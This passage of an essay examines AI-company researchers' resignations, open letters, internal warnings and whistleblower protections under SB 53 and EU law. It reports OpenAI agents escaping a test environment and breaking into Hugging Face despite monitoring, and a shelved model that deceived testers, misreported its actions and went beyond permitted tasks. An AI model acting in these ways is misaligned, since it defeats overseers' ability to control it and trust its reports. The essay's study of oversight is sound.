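By 10 September, the resignation post had more than 150 million views. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's statement in 2024 and about one million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Views count how many times a post appears on a screen, not how many people see it, but the difference is still very large. The argument was much the same, and Hinton was far more eminent than Coxon.

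Coxon attributed it to timing. He posted a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' computers during tests. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building them rapidly was not good, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates.

He also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Cascades can spread true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right.

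If anger about electricity helped spread the warning, officials may respond to the anger rather than the warning. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, had already moved to pause or restrict data centres that summer. Such limits might slow AI down a little, but they would not help anyone learn to control it.

### How politicians responded

Politicians from both US parties responded within days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special House session on AI. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote that a regulatory system could let research continue "in a way that doesn't destroy us". House members circulated a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to bring the chamber back early to pass AI safeguards. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

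The people with the most power to act were less eager. Johnson agreed that AI needed guardrails but said Congress could not rush and had to preserve America's lead over China. He proposed calling the companies to one big meeting. President Trump complained that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen.

Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", then blocked Mark Warner's AI safety bill less than three weeks later. He may have had good reasons to oppose that particular bill, but the episode shows that a politician who agrees a danger is frightening has committed to little.

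The heads of the companies also spoke up. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Altman agreed with him hours later. Coxon probably influenced the timing of their statements more than their views. Amodei had supported the option of slowing down since at least July, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

The next day, Coxon told NBC's *Meet the Press* that Congress should "insist and allow that the current labs regulate themselves" while it worked on a long-term law. He thought the companies' leaders were "completely genuine" about wanting to slow down. He feared that a law written around one safeguard would soon be out of date. He said a national "kill switch" would probably work on many AI systems for now, but might fail once a swarm of AI agents had hacked its way across the internet.

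This is a surprising view from someone who, five days earlier, had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The two positions are consistent if he had always blamed the race more than the leaders' characters. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Reporter.gr's Greek-language article *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, that no company could build human-level AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Self-regulation by all the leading companies together could count as a coordinated slowdown.

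But Coxon's own argument gives a reason to doubt that a voluntary agreement would last. If competition can make a well-meaning company cut corners, it can also make one break such an agreement, especially when nobody is checking. Anthropic has argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate, which is more than Coxon was asking Congress for in the meantime. When he testified in New York in October, he still wanted the developers to slow down.

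### Open letters from people who stay

Employees can also issue a joint public warning without resigning. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter on 4 June 2024. Kokotajlo helped to organise it with Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI researcher. Seven people signed by name, of whom only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was a current employee. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

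They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid people to criticise them over risks.
2. They should provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

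Under the third and fourth principles, staff could publish a forecast or a criticism at any time if it contained no trade secrets, but they would have to try other channels before making confidential evidence public. This distinction matches the usual ethical advice well and would give researchers a clear answer about what they may say and when.

OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous reporting line and its new Safety and Security Committee. In October 2024, it published its policy on raising concerns, which it said it had long had. AIWI also traces several whistleblower bills to the letter and the row over exit contracts. The letter's own effect is hard to judge, because the row had begun a month earlier and had already led to OpenAI's main concession.

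Signing does not seem to have ruined the careers of the named signatories. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Ziegler and William Saunders now work at Anthropic. But these people had rare skills, and the anonymous signatories may have had more to fear.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 had very different signatories. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, while Nolan gives more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist among them. The signatories argued that society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, and warned about the competitive pressure on companies. They wanted the US government to support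 tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

A junior researcher could sign this statement with little fear, because her chief executive or chief scientist had signed it too. Hundreds of current employees also have more recent knowledge than someone who left last year, and are much harder to dismiss as people with a grudge. They got this broad support by asking for less, so that someone who wants to stop training new models tomorrow and someone who only wants the ability to stop in an emergency could both sign.

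The leaders' signatures also make the statement closer to a request from an industry than a warning from its employees. Amodei, for example, could slow down one of the world's most advanced AI companies himself, though he may be right that doing so alone would only let competitors overtake Anthropic. Outsiders learned more about conflict within the companies from the 2024 letter, since six of its 13 signatories did not dare to give their names.

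A researcher who shares the concern but wants to keep her job could start by asking colleagues to sign a statement with her. It could include a more demanding commitment than the 2026 statement did, such as a promise not to work on a model that trains its own successor until outside evaluators have approved the safeguards. If enough of the people who train models made that promise, their company would find it hard to replace them all.

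### Does resigning empty the safety teams?

Six of the nine people in the table worked on safety, counting Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, and Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety reports. This fits Hirschman's fear that the people who care most leave first. When the head of a safeguards team resigns, the company may promote someone equally careful, but it may also choose someone who complains less. A few million people read about his resignation, but he is no longer there to object before the next model is released.

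Some researchers who resign continue to work on safety. Leike now leads safety research at Anthropic. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. The former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton, who signed the 2024 letter, runs the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. Resignations therefore cost the field as a whole fewer safety researchers than they cost the companies involved. But if careful people keep moving to Anthropic, its competitors will have fewer of them. Someone who leaves Anthropic also has no obviously safer large developer to join.

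The objection also doesn't fit Coxon well, because he worked on making models more capable. If Anthropic was moving too fast, losing him might have slowed it very slightly. By leaving, he also stopped contributing to what he thought was wrong, so Michael Davis's complicity theory would give him a stronger reason to leave than it gives most safety researchers. His appeal to other researchers is risky, though, because if the safety researchers answer it and the people who train the models don't, the companies will be racing with fewer safeguards.

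I think someone on a safety team should decide whether to resign based mainly on whether her work still affects what the company does. If she can still get biological testing extended from one week to six, she should usually stay and speak publicly about the broader danger if her employer allows it, as Hubinger did. If her reports haven't changed a test or a launch in a year, she has little influence left to lose. Before resigning, she could also tell her managers privately that she will leave unless they fix a particular problem.

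### Could alarm be good marketing?

One view is that warnings of extinction help AI companies attract investors, because a product powerful enough to end the world may also be worth a lot of money. The timing of warnings can look suspicious. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Nolan puts the valuation it hoped for at close to $2 trillion.

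Coxon expected the charge and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." The timing of his departure was stronger evidence than his denial, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still had a financial interest in AI through his OpenAI shares, but accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility and calling for limits on the whole industry was unlikely to raise their price.

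Hubinger and Marks are harder to judge, since they still work for Anthropic. Their statements probably helped the company by showing that it tolerates dissent. But Hubinger and Marks also told potential investors that Anthropic doesn't know how to control the technology it is racing to build, a message an ordinary marketing department would not have chosen. SiliconANGLE reports that some commentators thought Coxon's resignation could affect the company's share sale.

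Machine-learning researchers reported similar fears before AI companies had much to sell. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified that people lost control of advanced AI. Most of these researchers had no share sale to promote, although they may all have been wrong.

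The marketing objection is stronger against executives, who can profit from seeming both powerful and responsible. But a sincere and true warning can still help a company's sales, so we can't judge whether to believe it from its effect on the share price. A better test is whether the executive repeats it where doing so could hurt his interests. To sell shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a prospectus that discloses its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. An executive who thinks his product might cause human extinction ought to say so there.

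## Do companies act on internal warnings?

The last-resort condition asks a researcher to try internal channels before going outside the company, which makes sense only if companies sometimes act on warnings from their staff. In some documented cases they have, and in others they haven't. Most of these cases come from OpenAI, partly because a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk led several of its current and former leaders to testify in 2026. We therefore know more about OpenAI's failures than about its competitors', but it hasn't necessarily had more of them.

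### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back in less than five days. The episode is a good test of what a board can do with an internal warning, because senior colleagues had taken their concerns to the board, which had the most power over him, and the board had believed them.

Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, brought much of the evidence. He testified that he had spent months gathering it, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026). He sent other directors about seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents, with his own explanations. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had given him some of the material. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*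 (2026), some directors saw documents compiled by staff as proof that Altman was too untrustworthy for a job on which humanity's future might depend.

Some of the complaints were easy to check. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a safety committee that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. A director could check Altman's claim by asking the committee.

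According to the same summary, Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had run a trial of GPT-4 in India before the committee approved it. This is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on an internal safety review, because one of the two companies that ran the review went ahead without it. A board can't enforce a safety procedure if it doesn't know that somebody has skipped it. An employee who told a director about the India trial would have given the board a claim it could probably check in a day.

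Murati testified about another bypassed review. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

Her broader complaint, quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), was that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". To verify this, directors would have needed reliable accounts of both conversations. They would then have had to decide whether Altman had lied, changed his mind or told each person what they wanted to hear. Altman has attributed such criticism to his tendency to avoid conflict.

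When Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court about the directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly said he was unaware of them or asked to see the specific testimony. OpenAI won the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the suit was about the company's shift towards profit, so the verdict doesn't establish whether the directors had judged Altman correctly.

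The dismissal failed because the board could not persuade the people it affected. In public, the board said little more than that Altman "was not consistently candid". Even Murati, who had supplied evidence against him, wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared the company would fall apart.

Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Some were loyal to Altman but also had money at stake, because an investor had paused a deal that would have let many employees sell shares and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make employees work for his replacement.

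A more limited decision might have lasted, such as ordering the joint safety committee to send its decisions directly to the directors. That would have prevented another misunderstanding about GPT-4 without forcing every employee to choose a side, though it would not have satisfied directors who thought the chief executive was the problem. A researcher who takes a warning to her board would usually do better to ask for a missing test or a delayed launch than for a new chief executive.

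### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported both events in the *New York Times* in late September, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*.

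Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures. They spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages. In DT Next's reprint of the report, an OpenAI spokesman said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on its security practices.

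OpenAI had other chances to notice the problem. An internal team saw agents getting access to the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, according to the company's own report (cited in Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). On-call staff investigated the alarm and decided not to stop the test. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

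The case against OpenAI is a little more complicated because some monitoring was working in late June, and the people who saw its results misjudged them. Better monitoring might still have helped. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that it had replayed the incident with its new monitors and that they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Designing a monitor to catch an attack is easier once you have seen the attack, but the replay suggests that the two employees had asked for something useful and possible.

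An executive could fairly reply that most of the many warnings he receives don't come true. We don't know how many other emails about testing reached OpenAI's leaders that year, or how many described dangers that never appeared. If the leaders had stopped work for every warning, they might have released nothing.

But the reported answer to the two employees was about the schedule and did not explain why the existing monitoring was good enough. One useful sign that an internal channel has failed is that a manager answers a warning only by saying the launch can't wait. A manager who has considered the risk and explains why he thinks it is small has dealt with the warning, even if he turns out to be wrong.

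The warnings also stayed hidden for a long time. OpenAI replied to members of Congress about the attack on 31 August. According to Constantin, the members later complained that this reply had not mentioned the two employees. The public learned about the emails only because someone described them to journalists.

Outsiders who found security flaws had similar trouble. Patrick Wardle's team at the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. According to DT Next, the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until Wardle contacted friends at the company and its security chief directly. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the bug. An employee whose formal report gets no answer could also go directly to someone who understands the problem, who may act on it sooner than the office that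 is supposed to receive it.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that OpenAI presented the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public. Altman had asked employees to spend less time on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

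OpenAI then denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), and ETV Bharat published the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* had also reported that senior staff were taking over separate subjects, and it had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued the denial.

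The two sides therefore agree on much of the new arrangement but disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. Nobody appears to have lost their job in the change. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

The arrangement could help or hurt a researcher with a warning. TNW points out that warnings can go to a central risk team "to be filed rather than acted on", while specialists who sit with the engineers can look at a problem as it develops. A researcher worried that biological tests are too short would go to the head of biological risk, who should understand the concern immediately.

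A danger that spans several subjects is harder to assign to one specialist. Suppose a model misreports how it carried out its own biological tests. This concerns biology, deception and possibly security, and each specialist may assume that another is dealing with it. Jain could see the whole problem, but only if somebody brought it to her.

According to TNW, OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety groups, the superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Staff who saw this may reasonably doubt that the people they warn will still be in their jobs when the warning matters. But a reorganisation is weak evidence of whether a company listens to warnings, compared with the decisions it makes about its models. OpenAI made two cautious decisions about its models in the two months after this change.

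### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking first.

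OpenAI made a real sacrifice by calling off the launch. The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, and OpenAI expected to put it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI announced the decision just before its developer conference, where it has often shown new products. The *New York Times* report on the ignored emails attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers.

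This is probably the clearest public example of an AI company changing a major decision because of what its staff found. According to TNW, OpenAI had also slowed what was then its next model earlier that summer, in early August, after finding that the model's hacking abilities reached a threshold the company called critical.

These researchers had results, which may be why they succeeded when the two employees who wrote emails did not. They could show that the model behaved worse than the previous one, and OpenAI had a release standard to compare it with. The emails criticised the tests, so acting on them would have meant slowing down before anyone had measured a danger. If that is the reason, a researcher can improve her chances by attaching a measurement to her warning and naming the release standard the model fails.

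The other possible reason is timing. By late September, OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack and paused training of its most advanced models, and legislators were asking questions. Another embarrassing incident would have damaged the company. We can't tell from this decision whether OpenAI would have shelved the same model if it had been under less scrutiny and a competitor had been about to launch.

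The researchers were also doing their jobs at OpenAI. As far as anyone has reported, none of them had to go over a manager's head. The decision therefore shows that the company's ordinary tests can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence of what happens to someone who disagrees with the people in charge of those tests. The decision also covered only the release. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the problem and keep refining the underlying model, but that doesn't establish how the company would use the model internally.

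### What happened in 22 cases

AIWI has collected a wider set of cases. It found more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety or major technology companies, and by March 2026 had published 22 of them. Six involve people who gave their names. The other 16 involve anonymous insiders whose concerns became public between March 2025 and February 2026. The named cases, as AIWI describes them, show what usually has to happen before a company changes course:

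| Person and company | Concern | Did they try internal channels first? | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Yes | Google ended the project |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives blocked her research on the risks of language models | Yes | Google changed how it organised its work on responsible AI |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | The safety of driver-assistance features | Yes | Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles |
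| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexualised pictures from an image generator | Yes | Microsoft updated some safety features |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Algorithms that spread harmful content | No | Her testimony influenced EU and UK laws |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Limits on what staff could say about risks | No | His case may have influenced California's SB 53 |

AIWI says all six cases had some impact on the company. This is generous, because it counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, and a company can endure scrutiny without changing anything. Still, several of the changes were substantial, but the people involved did not bring them about alone. For example, other Google employees also campaigned against the search engine.

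Four of the six people tried internal channels first, and in all four cases the changes came after they had gone outside the company. Poulson spent about a month asking for explanations inside Google before he resigned. Jones took his concerns to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate, and still works at Microsoft. These cases suggest that outside pressure can succeed where an internal report has not. They don't show how often an internal report is enough, because an engineer whose manager fixed the problem promptly would have had no reason to go outside.

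All 16 anonymous insiders spoke to journalists. One group raised a concern very similar to that of the researcher with the shortened biological tests. In April 2025, these insiders said OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations of major models from months to days. According to AIWI, they described dangerous capabilities that earlier testers had not found until two months into a six-month testing period. A test of a few days could easily have missed these. It is unclear whether the insiders had first complained to a manager.

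In another of the anonymous cases, xAI's safety team raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and AIWI says the company did not act on them.

AIWI concludes that in every anonymous case, internal channels for the concern were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. AIWI did not contact any of the companies, which weakens this conclusion. A manager might have investigated a complaint and found a good answer that the insider never mentioned to a journalist. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 cases and xAI for five. Their channels may be worse, or reporters may just know more people there.

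### Why public cases overstate failure

The SEC found that about three quarters of its award recipients had first reported internally. Employees whose companies fixed the problem are mostly missing from this group because they had nothing left to report, so the figure doesn't show that internal reports usually fail.

One exception is the whistleblower who received a $37 million award, whose internal reports eventually worked. The case is in the SEC's records because the employer reported itself to the agency. If the employer had quietly stopped the misconduct instead, the case would probably never have become public.

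The public record can make companies seem to ignore most internal warnings even when they resolve most of them. Suppose employees at a group of AI companies raise 1,000 safety concerns and the companies resolve 900. If one in four of the unresolved concerns becomes public, compared with one in 300 of the resolved ones, the public will hear about 25 failures and three successes. Failures would then make up 89% of the known cases but only 10% of all the concerns raised.

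Now suppose the companies are much worse and resolve only 500. At the same disclosure rates, the public hears about 125 failures and about two successes, so 98% of the known cases are failures. It would be hard to tell the good companies from the bad ones by these percentages alone. The number of public failures is more informative, since it is five times as high for the worse companies. But it also depends on how many concerns people raised and how willing they were to talk.

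Concerns that are resolved internally stay private because neither side has much reason to publicize them. The employee has what she wanted and may owe her employer confidentiality. The company has little wish to announce that it almost launched something dangerous, and a test that ran for six weeks as planned is unlikely to make the news. People may not even recognize many successful warnings as warnings. If someone comments in a shared document that a test is too short and a colleague extends it, both would consider this routine work.

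Failures can stay hidden too, because a researcher whose manager ignores her may give up, especially if she has seen the company dismiss colleagues, as OpenAI did in October 2026. Companies can also choose which successes to publicise. OpenAI had good reasons to publicise GPT-6.1 Astra when it was trying to recover from the Hugging Face attack. The public record therefore shows that internal warnings sometimes fail badly, but it can't show how often they fail.

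A company could measure how it responds to internal warnings by listing every safety concern that staff raised in a year and recording whether someone changed a test or a launch, explained why no change was necessary, or never answered. A good explanation should count as a success, because some warnings are wrong. An outside evaluator could read a sample to check that the company had classified the responses honestly.

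AIWI cites a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT to search internal messages and documents for people who might have leaked information. OpenAI may be able to use a similar search to find warnings that nobody answered.

Until companies do this, a researcher's best evidence is how her colleagues' most recent safety concerns ended, and she can ask a few of them. If managers usually changed something or gave a proper reason for not doing so, she should probably give them a chance to respond, even a few days before a launch. If they usually said the schedule couldn't move, that is some evidence that another internal report would be useless.

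## Which warnings the law protects

A company can punish a researcher for a warning by suing her for breaking a contract or by dismissing her. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss people for any reason that no law forbids, so being right about a danger does not by itself protect her. Her legal protection depends on whom she told and what kind of concern she raised.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

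Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain that the terms would have barred former staff from ever criticising the company, even on the basis of publicly known facts. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

The exit contract went much further than a promise to keep secrets. A former researcher bound only by confidentiality could still say that OpenAI was moving too fast. The exit contract prohibited such forecasts as well as leaks.

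Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, which included non-disparagement terms. He had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Within days of Altman's promise not to take back anyone's vested shares, OpenAI dropped those terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from them, unless it had also agreed not to disparage them.

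Bullock and Arnold point out that this retreat did not change the law. OpenAI or a competitor could still write a similar contract. A court might refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk a lawsuit.

In July 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a letter to the SEC that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed its non-disparagement terms.

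No public penalty or settlement appears to have followed. The SEC doesn't usually confirm its investigations, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected the complaint or is still investigating. Even a successful complaint would have solved only part of the problem, because the rule covers only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. A contract could still bar a former researcher from telling a journalist about a dangerous model without breaking that rule.

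### Reports of a violation

The United States has no single federal law protecting all whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, while protections for private-sector workers generally apply only to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. These protections don't cover most warnings about AI safety.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, fills part of this gap. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, quotes the relevant text. The law protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a law or regulation. She can give it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.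 She can also testify before a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

The protection applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job, so employers cannot rely on the argument Ganz and Koch expected them to use, that a red-teamer who finds a problem is merely doing her job. It also covers someone whom the employer only suspects of having reported or being about to report, so a company cannot excuse a dismissal by showing that the person it dismissed had made no report.

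Until 2026, section 1102.5 did little for AI safety researchers because hardly anything that worried them was illegal. SB 53 changed this by making it illegal for a large frontier developer to break its own safety framework or to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer commits in its framework to six weeks of biological testing but cuts this to one, any employee in California can now report the cut with legal protection, even if they don't work on safety and only heard about it secondhand.

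### SB 53 and dangers that break no rule

SB 53 also protects some people who report a danger without identifying a violation, but this protection is much narrower. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A biological tester clearly qualifies, but the billing engineer does not, and someone who trains models without safety duties probably doesn't either.

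The law also excludes contractors. An analysis by the California Legislature lists their removal among the changes to the bill. The omission is significant because companies often hire outside specialists to run tests that their own staff lack the expertise for. A contractor who discovers that a model gives useful help with a pathogen may know more about the danger than any employee, but have less protection for reporting it.

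The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines in two parts. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to one of these results:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people; or
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, not counting any fall in the value of shares.

Second, the incident must involve a model doing at least one of these things:

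- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so this part of the law would not protect a researcher who objected to a lawful military use of her company's model.

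The researcher whose tests were shortened can meet these conditions more easily than most, since a biological weapon is on the list and could hurt more than 50 people. She still needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's conduct poses a "specific and substantial danger". A partial result in which the model corrected a mistake in a dangerous procedure would help her far more than a general feeling that one week is too short.

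Other serious concerns fall below the threshold. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Harm to children from a chatbot would rarely fit SB 53's definition of catastrophe, so someone with a similar concern would have to find a law that the product broke.

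The threshold can also make it easier for employees to report a company's false statements about a danger than the danger itself. Bullock and Arnold, writing before SB 53 passed, imagine a company that releases a model able to plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Its staff think anyone could get around the safeguards, and the company misrepresents its safety tests in public. A report about the danger alone might not be protected under SB 53, because the damage would be far below $1 billion. But if the company's statements misrepresented how it had followed its safety framework, an employee could report that as a violation.

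### Whom SB 53 lets employees tell

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports such a danger to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She doesn't have to raise it with the company first.

The statute's list of recipients omits the UK's AISI, the EU AI Office, METR and California's own legislature. CAISI should count as a federal authority because it is part of a federal agency, even though it can't penalise anyone. Congress is arguably a federal authority too, but the statute doesn't settle the question. Inside the company, a manager counts, but a colleague who has no power over the tests does not. It is unclear whether the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have the necessary authority over an employee, since their power is over who sits on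 the board.

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects disclosures to the press. A company can't use a contract to stop a safety researcher from giving the Attorney General test results that show a catastrophic danger, but it can still enforce an ordinary confidentiality agreement if she gives the same results to a newspaper.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates, which must cover both the investigation and the company's response. The process also includes quarterly reports, which the company may withhold from any officer or director whom an employee has accused. A small developer that trains a frontier model doesn't have to provide such a process, but it is subject to the same ban on retaliation.

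An employee can use the internal process with only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. A researcher with weak evidence may therefore have a right to report anonymously but no secure claim if the company identifies and dismisses her. She would be wise to collect more evidence before putting her name to the report.

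If the dispute reaches court, the researcher must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate and independent reasons. This helps the researcher considerably, because companies rarely say they dismissed someone for a warning. In the October 2026 dismissals, for example, OpenAI cited how the researchers had handled information.

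A judge can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. Even if she reported a danger, the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct, such as copying thousands of files she didn't need.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

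The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it. The Directive encourages them to use internal channels if these can deal with the problem safely, but they can go directly to an authority without losing protection.

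It also protects some disclosures to the public, which California does not. One route is to report to an authority first, with or without an internal report before it, and go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases. The other route allows someone to go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe one of these things:

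- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could do irreversible damage;
- she would face retaliation for reporting to the authority; or
- the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority may be colluding with the company.

These rules closely match the last-resort condition and its exceptions. A researcher whose company launches its model next week can't wait three months, so she would have to rely on imminent danger. If a court later decided that the danger was not imminent enough, she would lose her protection when it was too late to take the story back. A private talk with METR does not fit these rules well, because METR is not an authority and the talk makes nothing public.

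Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to people who report infringements of the Act, and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Kodama and Chen say this gives enforceable protection to employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. Before that date, to be protected, someone who reported a dangerous model had to connect the problem to another field that the Directive covered, such as product safety or data protection.

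The Directive mainly covers breaches, but it defines them broadly. They include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it, and breaches that have not happened yet but very likely will. Many specific dangers, such as a one-week period of biological testing that was too short, could therefore count as infringements of the AI Act. A forecast that the whole industry is heading for catastrophe would not count unless it came with evidence that a particular developer was ignoring its duties.

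European law may offer a little indirect help to staff outside Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the EU's code of practice, which Kodama and Chen quote. It commits them not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about serious risks from their models. Those people need reasonable grounds to believe the information, but don't have to show that anyone broke a law. The commitment could cover a researcher in San Francisco who writes to the AI Office, but it is a promise to follow a code, and she probably couldn't sue her employer for breaking it.

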